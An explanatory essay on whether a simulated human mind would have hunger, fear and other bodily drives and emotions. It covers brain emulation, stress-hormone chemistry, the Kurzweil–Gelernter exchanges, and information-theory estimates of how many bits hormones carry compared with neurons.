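# Would a simulated human mind have bodily drives and emotions?

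## What is a simulated mind, and what do hormones and neurotransmitters do in a living one?

A simulated mind is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. The technical term is whole brain emulation, and the popular one is mind uploading. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes scanning a brain's structure in detail, building a software model from the scan, and running the model on hardware where it behaves in essentially the same way as the original.

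Nobody has simulated a human mind, but people have argued for decades about whether one would get hungry, feel afraid or fall in love. Critics such as the computer scientist David Gelernter hold that these states need a body, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil replies that a body is easier to reproduce than a brain. Both positions rest on claims about what the simulation would contain and what the body's chemistry does for a living brain.

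### What an emulation would copy

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another mostly across tiny junctions called synapses. An emulation would need the neurons, the map of which neuron connects to which (the connectome), the strength of each connection, and the rules by which each neuron's state changes from moment to moment (the dynamics). Sandberg and Bostrom's working hypothesis is that engineers could build one without understanding the brain as a whole, because its large-scale activity would emerge from a complete database of parts and the local update rules. On this view, an accurate emulation would produce fear without anyone programming it in.

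A simulated mind, despite its name, has to be an emulation rather than a simulation in the strict sense. A simulation matches the outputs of its target by any means, whereas an emulation matches them because it has the same internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write convincingly in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it will most likely invent an answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory itself or report that there was none.

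Researchers have not settled how detailed the copy must be. In the coarser models, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. Finer models track ion channels and voltages along the cell, and still finer ones also track the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other molecules. An informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap put the likely answer within this range, though two participants hoped a coarser model would be enough and two suspected that the first emulations would need protein-level detail. The choice matters a good deal for emotion because only the most detailed of these models include the concentrations of signalling chemicals.

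It is also unsettled how much of the body a simulation must include. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that accurate behaviour requires simulating the brain and only some parts of the body. Zanichelli and colleagues leave the question open, but count hormones and neuropeptides among the signals that a working emulation would have to receive from outside. The usual proposal is to supply these signals through a simulated body, a model of organs, blood chemistry, senses and muscles that exchanges signals with the simulated brain.

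Existing work is far from any of this. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged finely enough to see synapses is about one cubic millimetre, some 0.00007% of the brain, and its first release included 104 fully checked neurons out of roughly 16,000 cells. Computer models have reached human scale only with simplified neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one with 86 billion of them, running on about 14,000 graphics processors at between 65 and 119 times slower than real time. Its wiring came from brain-scan estimates of how blocks of tissue three millimetres across connect, so it tests computing capacity and does not copy any particular person's brain. In the newest project, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), Stanford researchers plan to train an AI model on some 14,000 hours of brain imaging from about 100 people.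 Such imaging cannot resolve single neurons, so the result would be a simulation in the strict sense, however well it predicts.

Even small brains are hard to simulate. Biologists have long had a complete wiring diagram of the roughly 300 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*, and models based on it reproduce some of the worm's behaviours. But in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the doctoral researcher Davy Deng says that scientists have not yet managed to emulate the worm's brain activity. He concludes that wiring alone holds too little information, and wants to add the chemical signature of each connection. According to the Allen Institute's *how far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026), simulating a human brain is probably a few decades away.

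### A sudden fright

The missing chemistry is easiest to see at work in a single event, such as a lorry sounding its horn as a pedestrian steps off the kerb.

In the first stage, sound-sensitive cells in the ear excite neurons, and each neuron along the path releases a neurotransmitter, a chemical that crosses the synapse and acts on the next cell within milliseconds. The signal soon reaches the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that responds to threat. The amygdala activates the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that controls much of the body's internal state.

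The locus coeruleus, a cluster of brainstem neurons with branches across much of the brain, now releases noradrenaline over a wide area. Noradrenaline acts here as a neuromodulator, which means it changes, for seconds or longer, how neurons respond to their other inputs. Dopamine and serotonin levels also rise in regions including the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex, and *Anti-stress Properties of Atypical Antipsychotics* notes that the release can outlast the threat. Noradrenaline makes the pedestrian more alert, but accounts of its effect on attention differ. *Glucocorticoids and HPA axis regulation in the stress–obesity connection* describes attention as narrowing, while the antipsychotics paper describes it as shifting from sensory detail to a general scan of the surroundings.

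Meanwhile, the brain sends alarm signals down the spinal cord and out along the sympathetic nerves, which prepare organs for exertion. The parasympathetic nerves, which calm those organs, become less active. The heart beats faster and pumps more blood with each beat. One nerve ends in the core of the adrenal glands, above the kidneys, and triggers the release of adrenaline into the blood. All this takes seconds, and *Chronic Subordinate Colony Housing Paradigm* emphasizes that the route as far as the gland consists entirely of nerves. Adrenaline then reinforces the nerves' effects and makes the liver break down its stored carbohydrate, which raises blood sugar.

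A slower system also starts in the hypothalamus. Neurons there release corticotropin-releasing hormone (CRH), a neuropeptide, which is a small protein-like signalling molecule that neurons make and that can act far from where it is released. CRH travels through a short, dedicated set of blood vessels to the pituitary gland, just below the brain. The pituitary then releases a second hormone, ACTH, which circulates to the outer layer of the adrenal glands, and these secrete cortisol. The chain takes about 10 to 15 minutes to get going, according to *The Role of Chronic Stress as a Trigger for the Alzheimer Disease*. Cortisol may take up to 45 minutes to peak, according to *Music listening and stress recovery in healthy individuals*, so the peak can come long after the lorry has gone. *Labels Matter* describes this two-stage account as correct but oversimplified, and warns that calling cortisol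 "the stress hormone" overstates its role.

The body's response then acts back on the brain. Adrenaline in the blood cannot enter the brain because the blood-brain barrier, a tight lining of the brain's blood vessels, keeps it out. According to *LTP after Stress*, its effects instead reach the nucleus tractus solitarius, a relay in the brainstem, which prompts the locus coeruleus to release more noradrenaline. Cortisol does cross the barrier and spreads through the whole brain, but it acts only on cells with receptors for it, which are plentiful in the hippocampus, amygdala and prefrontal cortex. It also inhibits the hypothalamus and the pituitary, and so shuts off its own production. In rats, the equivalent hormone returns to its earlier level after roughly two hours. Throughout the response, other nerves carry signals of the pounding heart and quickened breathing to the brain.

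### Four kinds of signal, made in two places

The fright involves all four classes of chemical signal, and they differ in source, reach and speed.

| Class | Source | Reach | Typical time course | In the fright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotransmitter | A neuron | Usually the next cell, across a synapse | Milliseconds | Signals along the path from the ear |
| Neuromodulator | A neuron, often one with widespread branches | Many neurons over a wide area | Seconds or longer | Noradrenaline from the locus coeruleus |
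| Neuropeptide | A neuron | Near or far from the point of release | Usually slower than a fast neurotransmitter | CRH |
| Hormone | A gland or other tissue, into the blood | Distant organs, including the brain | Minutes to days, though adrenaline starts within seconds | Adrenaline, ACTH, cortisol |

The terms neurotransmitter, neuromodulator and hormone describe roles, and one molecule can have several. Noradrenaline is a neurotransmitter where a sympathetic nerve meets the heart, a neuromodulator in the brain, and a hormone when the adrenal gland releases it into the blood. CRH is called a neuropeptide because neurons make it, and a hormone because it travels in the blood. A list of the brain's chemicals is therefore not much use to a modeller unless it includes where each one is released and which receptors it acts on.

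Some of "the chemistry of the body" comes from the brain. The brain makes its own noradrenaline, which it keeps separate from the supply in the blood, and it also makes CRH. Cortisol comes mainly from the adrenal glands, but the brain synthesises some steroids of its own, as *Expanding our understanding of (mal)adapted stress physiology in psychiatric disorders* describes. A sufficiently detailed copy of a brain would therefore include much of the mechanism of fright, but it would lack the adrenal glands, the heart, and everything they send back to the brain.

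A simulation would need something to replace those missing inputs. The crudest option is a clamped signal, which engineers hold at a fixed value instead of letting it vary as it would in a living body. Clamping cortisol would remove both the surge after the horn and the hormone's regular rhythms. *Hypothesis on PTSD Pathophysiology* describes a level that pulses about once an hour, on top of a daily rhythm that peaks in the morning and is lowest around midnight. The alternative is a simulated body that calculates each signal as the simulation runs. How demanding that would be depends partly on bandwidth, the amount of information a signal can carry, measured in bits per second.

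### Drives, emotions and feelings

Much of the signalling between brain and body serves homeostasis, which means keeping quantities such as blood sugar, temperature and water content within the range needed for life. The brain has to sense these quantities to help regulate them. This sensing is called interoception. It covers heartbeat, breathing, hunger and temperature, and can happen without a person noticing.

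A drive is a motivational state that pushes an animal to meet a bodily need or reach a biological goal. Hunger and thirst are the standard examples. Sexual desire is also a drive, although going without sex does not cause anything in the blood to fall dangerously low.

An emotion is a coordinated change in brain, body and behaviour. When a frightened pedestrian leaps back to the kerb, the emotion includes the amygdala's activity, the surge of noradrenaline, the racing heart and the leap itself. A feeling is the conscious experience of that change, in this case what the fright is like for the pedestrian. Everyday English uses the two words interchangeably, and so do some scientists, which causes a lot of confusion in this subject.

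### Three questions in one

"Would a simulated mind be afraid?" can mean three things. Some notation from Sandberg and Bostrom helps to pull them apart. They describe a system by its state *x*, a rule *f* that carries the state forward under inputs *I*, and a function *g* that turns the state into outputs *O*:

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

For a brain, *x* is the state of all its neurons and synapses. The inputs include sights, sounds and the cortisol that arrives in the blood. The outputs include commands to the muscles and glands. A computer model simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if its rule is also the same as *f*, apart from a relabelling of the states. Noise and chaos rule out an exact match over time, so the realistic standard is that the model stays within the range of what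 the original brain might have done.

One question about behaviour, or *O*, is whether the simulated person would jump at the horn, snap at a colleague ten minutes later, or ask when dinner is. Observers could check this without looking inside the simulation.

Another question is about the internal states that produce the behaviour, *x* and *f*. Would anything in the model do what noradrenaline and cortisol do in a brain, such as changing how millions of neurons respond and then wearing off over the right number of minutes? Realistic behaviour is weak evidence that it would. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, with a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and ate. The essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that the brain model only chose among a few commands, while controllers in the virtual body, which other researchers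 had trained beforehand, did the walking and grooming. A short script (if there is sugar, feed; if there is dust, groom) would have made much the same video, so the fly could have gone to its food without being hungry.

The equations have no term for whether the simulated person would feel the fright. Sandberg and Bostrom make this a separate success criterion from correct behaviour and correct internal responses, but decline to examine it. Zanichelli and colleagues also leave out consciousness. Philosophers disagree about it. Functionalists hold that any system with the right organisation has the mental states that go with it, while biological naturalists hold that consciousness depends on properties of living or biological matter that computation alone does not supply. A perfect model of cortisol would help reproduce the internal responses but would not settle this disagreement.

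## What did Kurzweil and his critics say about emotion and the body?

Kurzweil and Gelernter both say that a copied mind would need a body. Kurzweil thinks that anyone who could copy a brain could also supply the body, with less difficulty. Gelernter thinks that computers are unsuited to the task. Each made his argument in parts, across a magazine symposium, an exchange of letters and a public debate, and some of those parts are not very consistent with each other.

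### Why Kurzweil's copy would need a body

Kurzweil described copying a mind in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), a panel discussion printed in the magazine *Partisan Review*. In his scenario, someone scans his brain in 2035 and recreates it in a large enough neural computer. The engineers have to understand the brain's local processes but not how the whole brain works, an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom later shared. The copy gets the original's pattern of connections and its neurotransmitter concentrations, which Kurzweil takes to hold his skills, memories and personality. It wakes up in the machine, recalls growing up in Queens, and is pleased to find that the technology works.

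Kurzweil told the panel that the copy would also need a body, "because he would quickly get depressed without one". He added that bodies are easier to replicate than brains, and that the copy could have a virtual body or a physical one built atom by atom with nanotechnology. He said the subject was complicated and there was little time to discuss it, and he gave no argument for either claim.

In his remark about depression, Kurzweil assumed that a copied brain with no body would already have an emotional life, though a miserable one, since anyone who can get depressed has moods. A critic who thinks that emotion comes from the body should instead expect the copy to be emotionally flat. In 2005 Kurzweil gave a fuller reason for supplying a body: so much of human thinking is about physical needs and desires.

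It is less clear why a body should be the easier part. Kurzweil often measures the brain's complexity by the size of the genome that specifies it. In ISCID's *Live Moderated Chat* (2002), an online discussion of his ideas, he estimated that the human genome compresses to about 24 million bytes and said that half of that describes the brain. The other half presumably describes the rest of the body, so by this measure the body is about as complex as the brain.

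Kurzweil could make a better argument based on learning. As he pointed out in the same chat, the genome sets only the brain's starting conditions, and the adult brain holds far more information because it learns. Kidneys don't learn in anything like the same way, which is partly why a surgeon can replace one person's kidney with another's. A standard kidney model, adjusted for size and age, might therefore work for almost anyone. In 2005, Kurzweil proposed something similar for parts of the nervous system. Engineers could use standard modules for basic functions such as processing sensory signals, and model in fine detail only the regions that make someone a particular person.

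Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) objects to using the genome to measure the brain's complexity, because a brain develops in response to input from its surroundings, including the body. The visual cortex needs visual input, and the motor system needs to work against gravity. This is a good objection to deriving a mind from genetic code. It is weaker against copying an adult, because a scan would record the body's past effects on the brain. But it does count against using a standard kidney, or at least standard limbs and skin, since the scanned brain would have spent decades adjusting to its own.

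### Gelernter's letter

In December 2005 the magazine *Commentary* reviewed Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. The reviewer, Kevin Shapiro, who researches the neuroscience of higher mental functions, was unconvinced. The magazine then printed letters from Kurzweil, who defended himself, and Gelernter, who agreed with Shapiro and added an argument about the body.

Gelernter thinks the mind moves along a spectrum every day, from sharp analytical focus, through drifting and free association, to sleep and dreams. Emotion matters more towards the sleepy end. He also thinks that emotion is the main ingredient in inventing analogies, and that creativity and intuition depend on analogies. TIME's *Encounters with the Arch-Genius, David Gelernter*, a profile that accompanied his later book *The Tides of Mind*, describes a possible mechanism, in which a dreaming mind connects memories that have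 only a feeling in common. On this view, a machine without emotion could be a good analyst, but it would not think as a person does.

Gelernter then argues in his letter that people experience an emotion with the whole body, so human thought needs a body "or a reasonable facsimile". He says nobody knows how to build one, with skin that reacts to emotion as human skin does and internal organs to match. He calls this a hugely complex problem in materials engineering that electronics cannot solve. He accepts that someone may solve it one day, but sees no reason to assume so.

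Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Human thought needs emotion.
2. Human emotion needs a body, or a reasonable facsimile of one.
3. So a simulated human mind needs a body or a facsimile (from 1 and 2).
4. Making the facsimile is a problem of materials, not of computing.
5. Nobody knows how to solve that problem, and there is no prior reason to expect that anyone will.
6. So progress in computing gives no reason to expect a simulated human mind.

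Premise 1 isn't needed to decide whether a simulated mind would be afraid, since premise 2 covers fear directly. But the letter offers little support for premise 2. Gelernter observes that emotions involve the body and concludes that they require it, which needs further argument. Embarrassment often involves blushing, but that doesn't mean a person who cannot blush is never embarrassed.

Premise 4 is plausible for a robot, whose skin has to be made of some material, but not for a simulated mind, which runs in software. A brain receives nerve signals from the skin and hormones from the adrenal glands through the blood. If a program supplied those signals and hormone concentrations at the right times, the brain model would respond as it would to a real body. Simulating a body is therefore a computing problem, though it may be a very hard one.

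Gelernter could reply that the material itself matters, whatever signals it sends. Later in the letter, he says that consciousness might require the exact molecular structures found in the brain. That would be a serious obstacle, but the argument for it doesn't need to mention organs or the rest of the body. If simulated skin fails because it is not made of skin, a simulated brain fails for the same reason.

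In his letter, Kurzweil defends his forecasts, his claims about brain scanning and his estimate of the genome, but never mentions emotion or the body. His silence doesn't show that he conceded the point, because he was replying to Shapiro and may not have seen what Gelernter wrote. Shapiro, who replied last, does not discuss the body either.

Shapiro's point about the cerebellum does largely apply to glands, though. Kurzweil had offered the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement, as a success for simulation. He said researchers understood its wiring well, though not yet all its patterns of input and output. Shapiro answered that the inputs and outputs are the interesting part, because they are what the cerebellum contributes to thought. Similarly, a model of how adrenal cells make cortisol is of little use to a simulated mind unless it also captures when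 the brain triggers its release and how the cortisol then affects the brain.

### The debate at MIT

Kurzweil and Gelernter debated at MIT on 30 November 2006 whether engineers could build conscious machines or only super-intelligent "zombies", which would behave intelligently without experiencing anything. KurzweilAI published the transcript as *Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness* (2006).

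Kurzweil and Gelernter began by agreeing that emotion is important, but they did not mean quite the same thing by it. Kurzweil's examples were being funny and expressing a loving sentiment, which people do in front of others. He called these the most intelligent things people do, and said a machine would have to master them to pass for human in conversation. Gelernter was more interested in what people experience in private, such as calling up a memory simply to enjoy it or getting a rush of adrenaline from a thought.

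Kurzweil gave a good answer in the open exchange after the speeches. He said that private states still have physical correlates in the brain, and that scanners are getting better at detecting them. A brain simulation should therefore have to match those correlates as well as the outward behaviour, which is a much higher standard than holding a convincing conversation. A copy that said it was frightened would fail if nothing inside it corresponded to the activity of a frightened brain.

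Gelernter had already brought up the body in his main speech, saying that when someone has an emotion, the body acts as "a resonator or a sounding board or an amplifier". This is weaker than what he had written to *Commentary*, though he may not have meant to weaken his claim. An amplifier needs a signal to amplify, so the comparison suggests that emotion starts in the brain and the body strengthens it. A copy with no body would then have faint emotions, whereas his earlier version implies it would have none.

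In the same speech Gelernter said that consciousness might depend on chemistry, on what the brain is actually made of, and that nobody has the right to dismiss that possibility out of hand. The moderator, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, returned to the point when he asked each man what would change his mind. Neither answered directly. Kurzweil said that different brain regions hold information in different ways. One might hold it in the positions of certain neurotransmitters relative to others, and another in the production of a unique neurotransmitter. He said that a computer can model these chemical processes at whatever level of detail is needed. When Gelernter later asked whether he thought chemical structure was irrelevant, Kurzweil said no, but that computers could simulate chemical interactions, and he cited protein folding as a recent success.

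The example was optimistic for 2006, and it concerns the shape of a single kind of molecule, which is far from predicting how a person's cortisol will change over a bad week. "Whatever level of detail is needed" also leaves open what that level is and whether anyone can take the measurements. Kurzweil himself thought that simulating the brain down to its chemistry was possible in theory but unnecessary, since engineers could work out what each region does and program the same function more efficiently. Engineers who wanted to preserve a particular person's emotional reactions would have to be sure that the chemistry they left out didn't significantly affect those reactions.

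Gelernter replied that a simulated chemical process produces none of the actual chemical. That is true, but the model receptors in a simulated brain need only a number representing the concentration of cortisol, which a simulated adrenal gland can provide. The objection is relevant only if the question is whether the simulated mind would feel the resulting fear.

By the end, Gelernter and Kurzweil had moved closer together on the body. Gelernter said that moving a mind into someone with a different body and different experiences could not produce an exact copy, because the entire being, including the body, would have to move too. Kurzweil agreed that another person would be like an incompatible machine, but he thought researchers would eventually gather enough data to simulate a specific brain, "including our body and our environmental influences". In his closing remarks, Gelernter said that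 people think with their brains and their bodies, and that "we'll have to simulate both".

That last remark seems to conflict with the letter, in which Gelernter said that no kind of electronics could supply a body. He may have changed his mind. He may also have been thinking of simulation only as a way to understand the body, since he went on to say that a simulator that cannot explain consciousness does not explain the mind. Either way, he did not repeat the point about materials, and without it his argument no longer shows that a simulated body is impossible.

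The TIME profile suggests where Gelernter's views ended up. He says there that "consciousness is the work of the whole body", and complains that AI researchers refuse to discuss emotions and the body because they have nothing to say about them. He allows that machines could learn to fake feelings well from a huge database that matched images and sensations with emotions, but he would still call them zombies because they would not feel anything.

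### Kurzweil's side as an argument

Kurzweil never set out his reply in one place. Assembled from what he said between 2000 and 2006, it runs:

1. A copied person would need a body.
2. What a body contributes to a mind is signals, some of them chemical.
3. Computers can model chemical processes at whatever level of detail matters.
4. Bodies are easier to reproduce than brains, and hormonal signals in particular carry little information.
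5. So anyone who could copy a brain could also supply the body it needs (from 2, 3 and 4).
6. So the copy would have the original's emotional responses.

Kurzweil and his critics both accept premise 1. Their important disagreement is over premise 2, which Kurzweil relies on without quite stating. He comes closest in his letter to *Commentary*, where he says that the senses turn the world into a flow of information and that brains consist of information processes. If the same is true of glands and organs, a good enough simulated body would do, and the rest of the dispute is about how hard it would be to build. If a biological body contributes something besides signals, no simulated body would be enough.

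Some people on Kurzweil's side of the argument give the body a smaller part than he does. *More on Computers and Consciousness* (2007), a blog post, responds to a reader who asked whether an AI with no chemistry could have emotions. It argues that emotions result from how brains process information, so being made of a different material doesn't rule them out. On this view, the brain alone produces emotions. A copy might still need a body to give it things to be emotional about, but not to have emotions at all.

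Conclusion 6 is about responses, and Kurzweil does not claim to prove anything more. At MIT he said that subjective experience lies outside science, and that his readiness to accept a convincing machine as conscious was a philosophical position. In *A conversation on creating a mind*, Kurzweil (2022) expects that people will accept an AI as a conscious person if it gets the joke and can express a convincing loving sentiment. This forecast about people's reactions could come true whether or not the machine felt anything.

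### The claim about bandwidth

In 2005, Kurzweil granted that the hormonal system has some influence on personality and skills. But he held that its bandwidth is quite low, because the overall level of each hormone matters, not the location of each molecule.

Cortisol illustrates his point. The blood mixes it, and a receptor in the hippocampus responds the same way to any cortisol molecule that reaches it. A simulation could therefore represent the cortisol in the blood with one number, updated periodically, instead of tracking billions of positions. The locations of the receptors matter a great deal, but the receptors are part of the brain, so a detailed copy of the brain would include them. The brain itself has about 100 trillion connections, according to the figure Kurzweil used at MIT, and each one can differ from its neighbours.

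This is the strongest part of Kurzweil's reply, because it gives a reason why the body's chemistry should be easier to reproduce than the brain. But it doesn't cover neurotransmitters, because Kurzweil thinks their position may carry information. It also doesn't cover the nerves that carry signals from the heart, gut and skin, because they run to particular places and their signals don't mix on the way.

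A simple signal can also have large effects. Blood alcohol level is a single, slowly changing number, yet it can alter someone's personality for an evening. IEEE Spectrum's *The Consciousness Conundrum*, a critique that names Kurzweil, describes hormones and other chemicals as modulating cognition "in ways both profound and subtle". Chemical signals could do this even at low bandwidth, but a simulation would have to reproduce both the chemical levels and their effects on neurons, and the effects could be much harder to get right.

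A simple signal can still be hard to predict. Tomorrow's temperature is a single number, but forecasting it takes a model of the atmosphere. To calculate a simulated person's cortisol from minute to minute, a program would need to represent what was frightening them, the time of day, and how the hypothalamus, pituitary and adrenal glands were affecting one another. Kurzweil's point limits how much information has to pass from the simulated body to the simulated brain, but not how much computation it takes to produce that information.

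### What happens to the drives

Most of this argument is about emotion, with much less about hunger, thirst and sexual desire. At a press conference during the 2011 Singularity Summit, someone asked Kurzweil what would happen to biological drives, and the motivation and emotion that come with them, as minds merged with machines. According to *The future cometh* (2011), he replied that people have a remarkable ability to sublimate their drives, or redirect them into other activities, and do so largely into innovation. This suggests what a copy might do with existing drives, but doesn't explain how it would get them. The reporter, not Kurzweil, then speculates that an AI might enter a positive "artificial emotional" state when it innovates.

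In the 2002 ISCID chat, Kurzweil had come closer to explaining the origin of drives. When a participant in an exchange about free will asked where motivation came in, he called it a high-level attribute, like intuition and creativity, inherent in anything with the complexity and organisation of a human being. That might explain ambition, but it does not explain hunger, which mice also have and which seems to depend more on an empty stomach than on complexity.

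In *Human Body Version 2.0*, Kurzweil imagines robots the size of blood cells that extract exactly the nutrients a person needs, order any missing ones over a personal wireless network, and pass the rest of the food through for elimination. A body like that would have no obvious need for hunger. This complicates his claim that a copy would respond as the original did, because the claim depends on a body that sends the old signals, and he would rather build a better one. Whether the copy ever felt hungry would then depend on how its body was designed.

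In *Would human uploads have emotions?*, a post to the Extropy mailing list, BillK (2024) writes that an upload could see and hear a mariachi band, but it would be like watching a video, and an emotional reaction seems unlikely. To have emotions, every upload would have to run its own version of the endocrine system, the glands and hormones that in his view evolved to drive emotional reactions. He thinks the sensible decision would be to leave that system out, because an upload would have no body to protect from danger and its superior reasoning would do the same job. He adds that uploads would be glad to be rid of the trouble that emotions cause. He signs off with a winking face and appends a chatbot's answer that agrees with him but adds no evidence.

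This argument is about whether anyone would bother to simulate hormones, not whether anyone could. Kurzweil and Gelernter would both reply that the engineers would have to. Kurzweil expects a copy without a body to get depressed, and Gelernter thinks a mind without emotions could not think like a human.

Leaving out the adrenal glands also raises a practical difficulty, because the copied brain would still have cortisol receptors and the program would have to hold cortisol at some fixed level, even if that level was zero. People whose adrenal glands stop making cortisol become seriously ill, so a copy running without any might be unwell rather than calm.

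## Do the body's chemical signals carry little information?

People were arguing about how much information hormones carry well before Kurzweil's 2005 letter. In 1999 Phil Osborn complained to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for technological optimists, that its members were treating the mind as nothing but wiring. He wrote that the mind also depends on hormones and thousands of neurotransmitters and similar substances, which are essential to focus, motivation and action. Robert Bradbury (1999), in *Uploads*, replied that "information is information", whether it travels as nerve impulses, as neurotransmitters crossing synapses or as hormones in the blood. He thought engineers would have to find out exactly what information each signal transfers, then encode it in whatever form suited the computer. For hormones, he imagined data packets giving the concentration and state of each one.

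Osborn made a similar complaint in March 2000, and Anders Sandberg (2000) answered in *Emotion and Cognitive Science* that no serious proposal for uploading leaves out hormones. But neither Sandberg nor Bradbury estimated how many bits a hormone packet would need. Osborn's list also grouped signals that carry information at very different rates, so Kurzweil's claim may be true of only some of them.

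### What a bit per second means

One bit is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Choosing among four takes two bits, and choosing among 32 takes five. If some possibilities are likelier than others, the average information is the entropy, which *Systems Biology* gives for a signal *X* with possible values *x*ᵢ as:

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*ᵢ) log₂ *p*(*x*ᵢ)

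A signal that almost always has the same value has an entropy close to zero, because someone could guess the reading without looking.

For the same reason, a slow signal carries few bits per second. If you measured cortisol a thousand times in one second, you would get nearly the same number every time, so the first measurement might supply five bits and the other 999 almost none. The rate depends on how often the signal changes to a value you couldn't have predicted from the previous one.

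### A rough estimate

Suppose that 100 hormones affect the brain, that each has 32 distinguishable levels, and that each takes a fresh, unpredictable level once a minute. Together they carry:

100 hormones × 5 bits ÷ 60 seconds ≈ 8 bits per second

If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons fires one spike (a brief electrical pulse) per second, and each spike carries one bit, the neurons together carry 86 billion bits per second, about ten billion times as much as the hormones.

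These are round numbers chosen for convenience, and different ones might give a different answer. One spike per second is probably a little high. A report on the brain's computing power from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation, estimates an average of 0.1 to 1, partly because spikes take a lot of energy. By one estimate it cites, an average of 1.8 per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. One bit per spike is probably low, at least for a single neuron. If a spike could fall in any of the thousand milliseconds in a second, its timing could carry about ten bits. But neurons often fire together, so much of the information one carries repeats what its neighbours carry.

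Neurons carry far more information than hormones even under assumptions unfavorable to Kurzweil. If each neuron fires once every ten seconds, and their signals overlap so much that each spike adds only a tenth of a bit, the neurons together carry 860 million bits per second. If there are 1,000 hormones with 1,024 levels each, all changing unpredictably every second, the hormones carry 10,000 bits per second. The neurons still carry 86,000 times as much. For the original 100 hormones to match the original neurons, each would have to change its level about 170 million times a second.

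The estimate also treats the blood as one well-mixed pool. If each hormone reached an independent concentration in each of 1,000 brain regions, the total would rise to about 8,300 bits per second, still ten million times less than the neurons carry. Kurzweil's claim about hormones therefore doesn't depend on an exact estimate.

### What a single cell picks up

The figure of 32 levels may even be generous, at least for a single cell. To measure how well cells sense a chemical, biologists expose genetically identical cells to different doses and record how strongly each cell responds. They then calculate how much the response *R* narrows down the dose, or signal, *S*. This quantity is called the mutual information:

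*I*(*S*; *R*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *R*)

The last term is the uncertainty about the dose that remains once the response is known. The channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any mixture of doses can produce.

The review *Application of information theory in systems biology* describes a well-known experiment of this kind, done by Cheong and colleagues in 2011. They exposed cells to TNF, a protein that immune cells use as a signal, and took snapshots of two proteins inside each cell that respond to it. The capacity was about one bit, roughly enough to tell whether TNF is present but not how much there is. Even this description slightly overstates the cell's precision. *Limits on information transduction through amplitude and frequency regulation of transcription factor activity* points out that one bit does not guarantee that two levels can be told apart without error.

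GnRH, unlike TNF, is a classic hormone. The hypothalamus releases it to make the pituitary gland drive reproduction. Garner, Perrett and colleagues (2015), in *Information Transfer in Gonadotropin-releasing Hormone (GnRH) Signaling*, measured responses to it in more than 10,000 individual cells per treatment. According to *Mathematical modeling of gonadotropin-releasing hormone signaling*, the experiments typically used eight concentrations, so there were three bits to transmit, and the cells transmitted less than one. In HeLa cells, a standard laboratory line, the activity of one signalling protein carried just over 0.6 bits after five minutes and less than 0.2 after an hour. Garner and colleagues measured 0.9 bits in the gene activity of cells derived from mouse pituitary after six hours. None of these cells were neurons, whose responses to cortisol could carry more or less information.

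A whole tissue can distinguish concentrations much better than one cell can. The response to GnRH, averaged over many cells, rises smoothly across a wide range of concentrations. If the cells' errors were independent, averaging over 1,000 cells would cut the noise about thirtyfold and add about five bits of information. So although a single cell could barely distinguish two levels, 32 may be reasonable for a patch of brain tissue.

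It is unclear why single cells transmit so little information. *How biochemical resources determine fundamental limits in cellular sensing* (2013) calculates that the 2,000 or so TNF receptors on a cell could transmit about five bits, so most of the loss must happen further inside the cell. It suggests that this may be because cells contain different amounts of the signalling molecules. *Individual yeast cells signal at different levels but each with good precision* fits this explanation. If each cell responds consistently but differently from the others, an experimenter who pools their responses will underestimate how much each could transmit. In a brain, a neuron's neighbours have had years to adjust to its particular way of responding, so one bit is a poor guide to how precisely a simulation should represent a hormone.

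The early experiments also measured cells at only one moment, which misses how the response unfolds. Following the same cells over time adds a little information. *Information-theoretic analysis of multivariate single-cell signaling responses* (2018) reports on cells given a five-minute pulse of TNF. Measuring them at the best single moment, about 20 minutes later, gave about one bit, and the full two-hour recording gave about 1.3. The extra information helped only to distinguish high doses from each other. *ALICE* (2026) introduces a newer way of estimating mutual information and reports 1.12 to 1.16 bits from a single moment, so the exact value depends somewhat on the method.

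The gain is larger when the signal keeps changing. Grabowski, Czyż and colleagues (2019), in *Limits to the rate of information transmission through the MAPK pathway*, modelled a common signalling pathway and found that the amount of information a train of chemical pulses could transmit grew almost in proportion to time. Nałęcz-Jawecki, Gagliardi and colleagues (2023), in *The MAPK/ERK channel capacity exceeds 6 bit/hour*, tested the pathway in human breast cells with a receptor that responds to blue light. They flashed the light at random intervals and tried to reconstruct the timing from each cell's response. They could usually place a flash to the nearest minute, though they missed many that came less than ten minutes after another. The pathway carried at least six bits per hour.

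Some hormones, including cortisol, come in pulses, so a count of levels could miss information in the timing of the pulses. But the rough estimate already allows each hormone five bits per minute, or 300 per hour, which is fifty times the rate Nałęcz-Jawecki and colleagues measured. Their figure is a lower bound, but their experiment used flashes of light, which are much sharper than anything the blood could deliver. They note that a single neuron can transmit tens of bits per second, thousands of times faster than the cells they tested.

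### Chemicals inside the brain

None of this applies to neurotransmitters at synapses, where the chemical is itself the neural signal and so has the same bandwidth as the neurons. The Coefficient Giving report estimates that between ten trillion and a quadrillion spikes arrive at synapses each second. It also cites an estimate by Martins and colleagues of about 55 quadrillion bits per second for the whole brain. Much of that total is repetition, because it counts a spike again at every synapse it reaches. Even so, Kurzweil's claim about hormones would be wrong by an enormous factor if it were extended to brain chemistry in general.

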